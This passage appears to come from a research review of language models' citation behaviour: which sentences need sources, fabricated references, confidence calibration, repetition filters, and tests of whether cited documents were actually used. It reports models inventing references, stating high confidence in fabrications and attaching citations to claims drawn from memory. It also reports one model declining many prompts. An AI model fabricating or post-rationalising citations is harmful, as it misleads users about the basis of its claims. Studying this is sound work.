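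Every model except Llama 1B chose "citation needed" sentences more often than people did. The excess was largest for Llama 70B, at 74.8% against 58.7%, which is 27.4% more in relative terms. (Ando and Harada's introduction attributes the 27.4% to closed models and a maximum of 19.5% to open ones. Their table has it the other way round, with 27.4% for the open-weight Llama 70B and 19.5% for the closed Claude Sonnet 4.)

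Models pick sentences that Wikipedia editors tagged "citation needed" more often than paid participants do. Ando and Harada attribute this to training data, in which the tag is very common. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example with sentences tagged after the models were trained. It is also unclear whether the models are making a mistake. The tag records that an experienced editor wanted a source, so the models may be closer to the editors' standard than the participants are.

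Models chose sentences with numbers as needing a source less often than people did. Mistral Small had the largest gap, choosing them 22.6% less often, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were within 1.5% of people. Wikipedia's practice supports the human choice. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) found numbers in 39% of cited sentences in high-quality English articles, but in only 17% of uncited ones.

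The result for personal names is weaker. Llama 70B chose sentences with names 20.1% less often than people did, and most models chose them less than half the time. Ando and Harada say people typically demand citations for names, but people chose these sentences only 51.7% of the time, which is close to indifference. The models seem to treat a name as a reason not to cite. That is riskier than people's near-indifference when a claim is about a living person, a case where Wikipedia's rules are strict.

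### How much agreement is possible

Ando and Harada conclude that models match human preferences only weakly, with agreement of about 60%. But we can't tell whether that is poor without knowing how often two people agree, and we can't calculate this from their data because only one person judged each pair.

How good DeepSeek's 62.7% is depends on how often people agree with each other. If 75% of people would choose the same sentence in every pair, two randomly chosen people would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so DeepSeek would agree with a single judge about as often as another person would. A perfect model, which always picked the majority's choice, would do so 75% of the time. If 90% of people would choose the same sentence, two people would agree 82% of the time and a perfect model would reach 90%, both far above DeepSeek's score.

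Careless answers lower the ceiling further. Ando and Harada repeated two items in each batch and kept only batches with consistent answers, but someone clicking at random would pass that check one time in four. The check also measures each person's consistency, not agreement between people. Having a second person judge a few hundred pairs would show how much people agree.

Other studies suggest that people often disagree on such questions. Redi and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences that needed a citation and asked them to pick the reason from eight options. The workers agreed 63% of the time, although some sentences fitted more than one reason. As noted earlier, individual Wikipedia editors also wanted sources for many sentences that other editors had left uncited.

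*ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports human scores from an earlier test by Buscaldi and colleagues, which used 133 sentences from recent scientific papers. Scientists had an F1 score of 81.8 when deciding which sentences needed a citation and 61.7 when they also had to find the exact position. An older program with some hand-written rules scored 81.4 on the easier task, almost the same as the scientists. These tasks differ from Ando and Harada's, so the scores can't serve as the ceiling for their pairs, but they make it unlikely that the ceiling is close to 100%.

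### Training models on human choices

Ando and Harada also tested whether preference training, which adjusts a model using pairs of outputs of which people judged one better, would bring models' judgements closer to people's. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method.

1. The developer collects prompts with two possible outputs, a preferred one *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻. Here the prompt contains two sentences, and the outputs are the two possible choices.
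2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference.
3. For each output, the software computes how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than the frozen copy is: *r*(*y*) = log *P*(*y*) − log *P*_frozen(*y*).
4. It then computes the loss, −log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
5. It shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next pair.

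At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both values of *r* are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred choice by 1 and lowers that of the rejected choice by 2, then with Ando and Harada's setting of β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(0.3) = 0.55. As the gap between the two choices widens, each further step lowers the loss by less, so training pushes the model away from the frozen copy less strongly. A larger β makes this happen sooner.

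Ando and Harada trained five open-weight models on 1,206 pairs, used 100 more to decide when to stop training, and tested the models on 1,288 others. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. They report improvement relative to each model's agreement before training. The last column below converts these figures into approximate agreement rates, assuming each model started at its rate on the full set of pairs.

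| Model | Relative change | Approximate agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +11.8% | 50% → 56% |
| Mistral Large | +9.7% | 60% → 65% |
| Llama 3B | +9.1% | 56% → 61% |
| Mistral Small | −0.2% | 57% → 57% |
| Llama 70B | −1.6% | 62% → 61% |

The average change was +5.76%. The two declines are small enough to be chance, since a result on 1,288 pairs can easily be off by two or three percentage points. Gains of five or six points are harder to attribute to chance. Mistral Large agreed with people about 65% of the time, more often than any of the 11 untrained models did, so human choices are at least that predictable.

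Ando and Harada say that the training can reduce Wikipedia's influence on the models' choices. But they report only overall agreement after training, not whether the models still chose "citation needed" sentences too often. The test pairs came from the same Wikipedia material and the same group of participants as the training pairs. A model could do better on these pairs and still place citations badly in its own answers, a problem Ando and Harada leave for future work. Other training methods reward citations in whole answers instead of choices between isolated sentences.

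### Newer models and yes-or-no questions

In studies from 2026, researchers mostly ask newer models whether a sentence needs a citation, or where in a text citations belong. Unlike a forced choice, these questions can show that a model would add too many citations. But the researchers compare the answers with what editors and authors did, as in *CiteWorth*, not with what readers want.

Quaremba and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences from high-quality Wikipedia articles, half of them with citations. In English, the two models were right 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt, while small models trained for the task reached about 90%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 80.6% with a longer prompt that included Redi and colleagues' list of reasons, and to 82.0% with the short prompt and four worked examples. Some of the errors therefore came from not knowing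 Wikipedia's conventions, which a prompt can supply.

Results were much worse in some other languages, partly because of the labels. On German Wikipedia, a single citation sometimes covers several paragraphs, so the researchers' method could mark a sourced sentence as needing no source. Wrong labels also affected a test of one of their small models on 99 sentences from randomly chosen English articles, because many sentences in ordinary articles need a citation but don't have one. The model's measured accuracy was 62.6%, and it rose to 86.9% after the researchers corrected the labels by hand.

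The Wikimedia Foundation has built a system that flags Wikipedia sentences in need of a citation. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's small model was right 67.6% of the time across ten languages, compared with 56.0% for Llama 3 70B, a much larger model from 2024 without special training. Llama mostly erred by flagging too many sentences, about 73% of the test set, when only half had a citation. The small model's results improved considerably when its input included the section title and neighbouring sentences, which suggests that Ando and Harada's isolated sentences were a hard test for both models and people.

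Some models show a similar excess on scientific papers. Huang and colleagues removed the citations from introductions of computer science papers and asked models to mark where they belonged. GPT-5.1 marked about twice as many places as the original papers had, and only 28% of its marks were right. Qwen3-Max marked fewer places than the originals had. So did a model with only 4 billion parameters that Huang and colleagues had trained for the task, but 74% of its marks were right.

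In a separate test on 200 paragraphs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, came much closer to the authors' own placement of citations. It marked about as many places as they had, and 76% of its marks were right, compared with 35% for GPT-5.1. But the papers date from 2024 and 2025, and Huang and colleagues think they were probably in the large models' training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore have reproduced some of the citations from its training data instead of judging where they were needed.

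## Experiments that ask models for references without a search tool

Once a model has judged that a sentence needs a source, it has to find one. Researchers test how well models can do this from memory by asking them for references and looking each one up in databases of published work. The share of references that exist is an upper limit on *q*, the chance that a citation is sound.

### How the request affects the references

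Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models 101 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, three times each. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers on a topic, some for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, and some for five papers chosen from a list in the prompt. The answers contained 69,557 references, and Naser classified 41.7% of them as hallucinated.

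That figure depends heavily on how the software decides that a reference is real. It first used text patterns to find anything that looked like a reference, and split it into authors, title, journal, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). It then looked for the closest record in three databases, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored the match out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

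Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference needed a score of at least 80% to count as real.

Many references to real papers score below 80. Suppose a title has ten different words and a model leaves off its four-word subtitle. The title similarity is 6/10, so even with the right authors and year, the score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76. A reader could easily find the paper, but the software counts the reference as hallucinated. Naser therefore also reported the results with a threshold of 65.

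| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
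| All references | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower threshold seems to be a better indicator of whether a work exists. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and 75 that scored below 65. It found 71 of the first group and 8 of the second. If those proportions hold for the whole collection, about 17% of the references name works that don't exist. Most of the other failures are real papers with mistakes in the title, authors or year.

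Naser also ran a control in which the models explained the same topics without giving references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that models fabricate references because they are asked for them, not because of an intrinsic tendency. But the control prompts told the models not to cite papers or authors, so the result shows that they followed this instruction, not how often they would add references if the prompt didn't mention them. The software was also stricter here, counting a citation only if it found at least two of three features: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. A passing mention of a researcher and a year therefore didn't count.

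The prompts that did ask for references from memory told the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident exist. A model that can recall only five must break one of these instructions. Requiring a set number of references removes the decision rule's option of leaving out a doubtful one.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared strict and free prompts using 36 academic-style documents generated by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while free prompts more often led to unsupported claims about concepts. An average of nine documents per system is too few to estimate the size of the effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low number of false references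 as success, because a model that stops citing may still make the unsupported claim, leaving the reader no reference to check.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) varied the request more systematically. They put 144 academic questions to four models, mostly from 2024, and asked in five ways for a short text with a reference list. The table shows the share of references that their software confirmed as existing.

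| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Five, all from a given range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Eight, for a survey of several approaches | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Five, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Eight, with all three conditions | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

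The range of publication years, which always ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, harmed the results most. The software couldn't confirm most of the references, but at most 2.7% had a year outside the range. Checking only whether the output followed the instructions would therefore have found little wrong.

Asking for more references did not always lower the share that could be confirmed. When the prompt asked for a survey with eight references instead of another kind of text with five, the share rose by nine percentage points for Claude Sonnet and fell by seven for Qwen. Surveys tend to cite well-known works, and Claude Sonnet may have done better because it could recall more of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of references from that of the kind of text, because the prompt changed both.

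Zhao and colleagues classed between 36% and 61% of references as "unresolved", meaning that they were partial matches. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 4 existed, 16 were fabricated and 15 remained unclear. Far more existed in Naser's middle band, 71 out of 75. One reason may be that Zhao and colleagues' title measure is more forgiving of extra or missing words, so an invented title made from a field's stock phrases can reach a middling score. Partial matches are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula used to score them. Even if Zhao and colleagues reassign the unresolved references in the proportions they found by hand, no more than 52% of any model's references exist under any of the five requests.

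### Recent and little-known works

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. They counted a reference as valid if its title was at least 90% similar, letter by letter, to a real work's title. Without search, the share of invalid references ranged from 14.7% for DeepSeek to 95.3% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It didn't change consistently with the number of references requested (10, 20 or 30). The prompts demanded an exact number and forbade an empty list, so the models couldn't give fewer references without breaking the instructions.

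Among references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of this rise may come from models giving recent dates to the references they invent, which would raise the rate for recent years however well the models recall real papers from those years.

Naser's comparison avoids this problem because the prompt set the period. All ten models did worse on recent advances than on influential papers, with average rates of 74.1% for recent advances and 55.0% for influential papers. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7%, so the total must include other, easier references. These probably came from the prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from. If so, the rates in Naser's table understate how often references from memory fail to reach each threshold.

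New papers and older papers that few people discuss appear in few or no training documents, so Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays predicts errors on both. Naser's comparison of fields fits this explanation. Models hallucinated 26.6% of references in AI, where much of the literature is free online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where subscription journals publish most of it. The typical confirmed reference had about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in these fields. Models without search therefore mostly recall famous works, which are also the easiest for readers to find themselves.

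Even with search, models cite new papers less accurately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with search to write complete bibliographic entries for real papers, given their titles and authors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for popular older ones.

### Models that decline to give a reference

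The newest of these experiments gave models more freedom to withhold a reference. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026. Four kinds of result were possible:

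- In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the reference was fabricated, meaning that its title matched no work in four databases.
- In 30.9%, the work existed and the model gave an identifier that led to it.
- In 12.0%, the work existed but no identifier led to it.
- In 1.7%, the model declined.

Newer models do better on average, but the five released in 2026 still fabricated 35.3% of references when asked for a specific one. Topaz and colleagues chose 50 of the 69 passages because the published paper had a fabricated reference at that point, so the rates may not apply to ordinary passages.

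Even when models named a real work with a working identifier, they got the list of authors right only 51.7% of the time. They typically gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, with every field correct in 54.6% of its responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, both explaining that they couldn't supply reliable details. Every other model declined less than 3%. Opus 4.8 also had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all its responses, but the rate rises to 21.3% when counting only the prompts it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly every prompt and fabricated only 13.0% of the time.

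Despite this caution, Opus 4.8 does worse than Sonnet 4.5 under the decision rule with the earlier values for an ordinary claim, where an unsound citation does harm *L* = 4. Its responses have an average value of about −0.13, compared with about +0.14 for Sonnet 4.5. Both figures generously count every real work as sound. Opus 4.8 has the higher average value only if *L* is above roughly 13, and at that point giving no references would be better than using either model.

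Declining helps only if a model withholds the references it would have got wrong. Topaz and colleagues' data can't show whether Opus 4.8 did this, because we don't know what it would have written for the prompts it declined. A researcher could insist on an answer to those prompts and compare the fabrication rate with 21.3%. If the two rates were similar, the model would be declining more or less at random.

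### Asking a model how sure it is

A simple way to choose which references to withhold would be to ask the model how confident it is and use its answer as *q*. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, collected such figures in July 2026 by asking which article of a law governs a given matter. Half of the 120 questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and half concerned the much less widely discussed Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. Every prompt allowed the model to answer that no such article exists or that it was unsure.

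On simple questions about the GDPR, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B named the right article 94% to 100% of the time. On the Saudi law, they did so only 7% to 40% of the time and mostly cited a wrong article. Whether the question was in Arabic or English made no consistent difference, so the models' difficulty was with the law itself.

Some questions had no correct article. One kind asked which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that actually appears only in the regulations made under that law. The models fabricated an article in six of nine responses to these questions. Across all the unanswerable questions, they correctly abstained 89.3% of the time for the GDPR but only 50.0% for the Saudi law.

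The models' stated confidence gave almost no indication of which citations were fabricated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. A rule that accepted any citation with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 would have accepted 91% of the fabrications. The experiment produced only 90 fabrications, nearly all about one law, and usage limits cut it short at 372 of 720 planned responses, only 55 of them from Gemini. That is too small a test to give precise rates, but a gap of 0.04 makes it hard for any threshold to separate fabrications from correct answers.

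Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, with search switched on, to judge 100 references each, half of them valid. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, while guessing would have given 50%. They accepted about 30% of the valid references and more than half of the invalid ones, which suggests an unusual set of test cases, perhaps with obscure valid papers and small errors in references to famous ones. The result shows that a model's verdict can be badly misleading, but 38% is unlikely to be its accuracy on ordinary reference lists.

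### Comparing repeated answers

Naser found that repetition was a much better signal. The software confirmed 28.6% of references that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt, and 88.9% of those that appeared in two or three runs. Agreement between models worked the same way. The software confirmed 16.5% of titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of titles that two gave, and 95.6% of titles that three or more gave.

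These figures may be too favourable, because Naser doesn't report them separately for the prompts that supplied a list of papers. If the counts include those prompts, some references recurred because every run and model had the same real papers to choose from.

Xu and colleagues' experiment supports the pattern without such lists. In repeated runs of the same prompt, 100 valid references from GPT-5 contained about 49 different titles, while 100 invalid ones contained about 96. For DeepSeek, the numbers were about 42 and 77. Valid references recurred more often than invalid ones in all 13 models. The prompts included a few example papers from each area, so copying may account for some of the repetition among valid references.

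Asking a model the same question several times helps identify real references because the model can invent many plausible titles but has few real papers to choose from. Suppose that in each run, a model names the same real paper half the time, and otherwise picks one of 1,000 equally plausible invented titles. Over three runs, the real paper has a 50% chance of appearing at least twice, while the chance that any invented title does so is below 0.1%. In this example, nearly all repeated references are therefore real, compared with about 20% of those that appear once.

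A single answer doesn't show how uncertain the model is about a reference, because an invented title looks as definite as a real one. A confidence figure beside the reference is also text that the model predicts, and formal references in the training data rarely express doubt. Running the prompt repeatedly measures how widely the model's answers vary. Kalai and colleagues argue that the model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training. If enough of that calibration remains after later training, the variation can reveal uncertainty even when the model always gives its confidence as "0.9".

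The method fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If the model in the example had only five plausible wrong answers instead of 1,000, about 78% of repeated references would be real. With only one, the figure would be 50%, so repetition would add nothing. The Saudi law has 43 articles, and the models in Alrajeh's experiment wrongly cited the same few for many unrelated questions, including Article 13 twelve times and Article 7 ten times. Repeating the prompt would probably have produced the same wrong article, so repetition is better suited to book and paper titles than to article numbers.

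Models can also name the same work because they come from the same developer. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, while most pairs had 15% to 25%. Agreement between two related models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated ones. Separate fabrications seem to differ, though. Topaz and colleagues found that, for the 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, the models' answers had little in common with the published fabrication.

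Researchers had the idea of comparing repeated answers early on. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models each generate 1,000 titles of computer science works, and labelled a title as invented if a web search for the exact wording found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and GPT-3 73.6%. They then tested two ways of questioning a model about its own titles:

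1. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work exists and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.
2. In the indirect method, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it. The same model then estimated how far the lists of names overlapped.

The indirect method is modeled on police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. It worked better than the direct method for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and about equally well for GPT-4. With GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time using the indirect method and 89% using the best direct question. Combining the methods gave the best results for every model.

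Asking a model directly is therefore sometimes useful. Agrawal and colleagues asked in a fresh session and averaged ten answers, so their score also reflects how much the answers vary. Alrajeh used a single confidence score, generated together with the citation. The models and tasks also differed, so a fair comparison would need both kinds of score from the same model for the same references.

The indirect method failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method could also judge a real reference to be invented, because a model can recall a title without its authors. Topaz and colleagues found that models often invent the co-authors of real papers, which suggests that this problem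 persists and that comparing only first authors may be safer.

### Using repetition to decide whether to cite

For an ordinary claim, the thresholds for *q* were 0.84 at *L* = 4 and 0.60 at *L* = 1. The table compares Naser's figures with these thresholds and again counts any confirmed work as sound.

| When the reference appears | Share confirmed | Value of citing, *L* = 4 | Value of citing, *L* = 1 |
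|---|---|---|---|
| In one of three runs | 28.6% | −2.77 | −0.63 |
| In two or three of three runs | 88.9% | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| From one model only | 16.5% | −3.38 | −0.87 |
| From two models | 87.4% | +0.17 | +0.55 |
| From three or more models | 95.6% | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Repeated references pass both thresholds, while one-off references pass neither. A developer could therefore run a prompt three times and show only the references that recur, at three times the cost. Filtering by stated confidence would not work as well, because nearly all the fabrications in Alrajeh's experiment would pass the filter.

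But the margin at *L* = 4 is small, and the table covers only whether the work exists. If nine in ten of the repeated works also supported the sentence, *q* would be 0.889 × 0.9 = 0.80, which is below 0.84. The *OpenBioRQ* audit found full support much less often than that. Repetition can remove most invented references, but checking whether a work supports the sentence still requires reading it.

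The filter also discards real works. More than a quarter of the references that appeared only once were real, and the true share is probably higher, since Naser's software rejects many real papers cited with small mistakes. The filter keeps the works that a model recalls most readily, so a reading list built this way would lean even more towards famous papers. Agrawal and colleagues plotted this trade-off as a curve for each model. Requiring a higher score leaves fewer references, but a smaller share of them is invented. A student looking for a first overview might accept a strict filter, but someone who needs every relevant study would lose too many of them.

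Naser also trained a small program to spot hallucinated references from their text alone, without checking a database or running the language model again. Hallucinated references name slightly fewer authors than confirmed ones, and only 5% of them contain "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. The program scored a hallucinated reference as more suspicious than a confirmed one 87.6% of the time, and 83.4% of the time on average for models that it hadn't seen in training. That is accurate enough for choosing which references to look up first. But because the threshold of 80 determined which references were labeled as hallucinated in training, the program partly detects sloppy references to real papers.

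### How often current models guess

Most models in these experiments are a year or more old. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched in October 2026 by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers newer ones. It consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

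Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. This means that on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a model can have a low rate simply because it often declines to answer.

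The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, this rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% confident, a much lower threshold than the 84% given above for an ordinary citation. The benchmark also tests answers, not citations. A model that declines to answer a question about a drug may still invent a paper when a user asks for eight references on it, and none of these rates measure how often that happens.

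## Experiments on whether the model used the source it cites

A model given documents may still answer from memory and cite one that happens to agree. As in the example of Germany's capital, the sentence and the link look the same whether or not the model used the document. Researchers therefore change a document, or the model's internal calculations, and check whether the answer or the citation changes too.

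### Planting words in documents

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They gave it 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change which documents a model cites if its answer stays the same.

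1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers Carl Weathers and cites documents 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, typically about four tokens, to the end of a document that the model didn't cite for them. In this case they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same words. Here it cited documents 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

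| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases | Same statement reappeared | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" comes from the second row (273 out of 476). It is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have read the actor's name in documents 1 and 2 and cited them faithfully before also citing the Nixon passage. The experiment shows that a few matching words are often enough for the model to cite a document, but not how often the model answered from memory.

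The 57% is also harder to interpret than the 12%, because a relevant document may nearly support the claim even without the added words. Wallat and colleagues checked this by giving the model only the altered document. It then produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 41% when it received documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the claim, but the model's answers were unstable even with good evidence, since it reproduced the statement less than half the time from documents it had cited.

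Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a planted document only by dropping its original citation. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead of the article on Heath Ledger, which was still in its input.

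With relevant but uncited documents, 14.0% of Qwen's citations moved on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other question sets with Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on a set with ordinary web pages. The comparable figure for Command R+ is 39%, including cases in which its statement changed. With documents from unrelated questions, the results are close, at 9% for Command R+ and 11% for Qwen. Command R+ cites three documents per statement on average, so it may readily add another on the same topic, whereas Qwen had to drop one to cite another.

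Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited the same document without the planted words, a control that the original experiment lacked. The model never cited the relevant but previously uncited documents, because removing the words restored the original input and the model was set to give the same output each time. It cited documents from unrelated questions 0.2% of the time. The planted words therefore caused nearly all of the citations to documents that contained them. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better than that model.

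But the planted words are in the document, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered document could count as following this instruction. They didn't check by hand how many of the citations could be explained this way.

### Changing a fact in the documents

Another approach is to change a fact in the cited source and see whether the model's answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused* with six open-weight models and 800 questions. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the source passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that reports the new number used the passages, while one that repeats the old number relied on memory.

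For example, when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, a model wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967. When the passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, the same model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of them anyway.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
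| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a document about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so the presence of a citation was almost no evidence of where the number came from.

Still, most answers followed the passages, even when the model could have answered from memory. In 191 of the 220 cases where Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages, it reported the false one after the edit. We therefore can't conclude that a citation is post-rationalised just because the model could have answered without the source.

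The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the new year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the original passage, with its believable date, so the small changes give the better estimate. Qwen2.5-14B's rate with small changes was 8.5%. In about a quarter of cases in the main test, this model reported the false date but added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

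Small oversights can distort such experiments. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". After they corrected this, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They also tested whether four entailment models, the usual tools for checking citations, could tell claims from memory apart from claims taken from the passages. The average score was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. That may be true in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. The entailment models didn't detect that the cited passage contained a different number, so they also failed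 to check whether the citation was correct.

### Tracing a citation inside one model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the calculations that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add a citation. In each of the model's layers, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP processes each token separately. The researchers used activation patching, which copies the numbers these parts produce, called activations, from one run of the model into another.

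1. The prompt tells the model to cite a document as "[1]" if it uses information from it, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.
2. In one run, the model receives a relevant document: "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt then asks for the capital of Uganda and begins the answer with "The capital of Uganda is".
3. In the other run, the question is the same, but the document contains an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form.
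4. After the answer, the researchers compare the model's raw scores, or logits, for two possible next tokens: "[", which would start a citation, and ".", which would end the sentence. The difference, *D* = logit("[") − logit("."), measures the preference for citing.
5. They replace one activation with its counterpart from the other run and measure *D* again.

The effect of the swap is

score = (*D*_patched − *D*_irrelevant) / (*D*_relevant − *D*_irrelevant).

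Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second raises *D* to −1, the score is (−1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.17, which means that copying this head's output alone restores 17% of the preference for citing.

The citation depended heavily on the model matching the word "Uganda" in the question with the same word in the document. The first layer's MLP processes the word in the document, and later parts of the model carry the result to the word in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activation at its "Uganda" was enough to restore or remove the citation.

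Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the preference for citing. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of that preference, but copying in a single head from the relevant run typically restored only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold together before the model cites. Later parts of the model raise the score of "[" relative to ".", but this measure can't show whether they encourage a citation or delay the end of the sentence.

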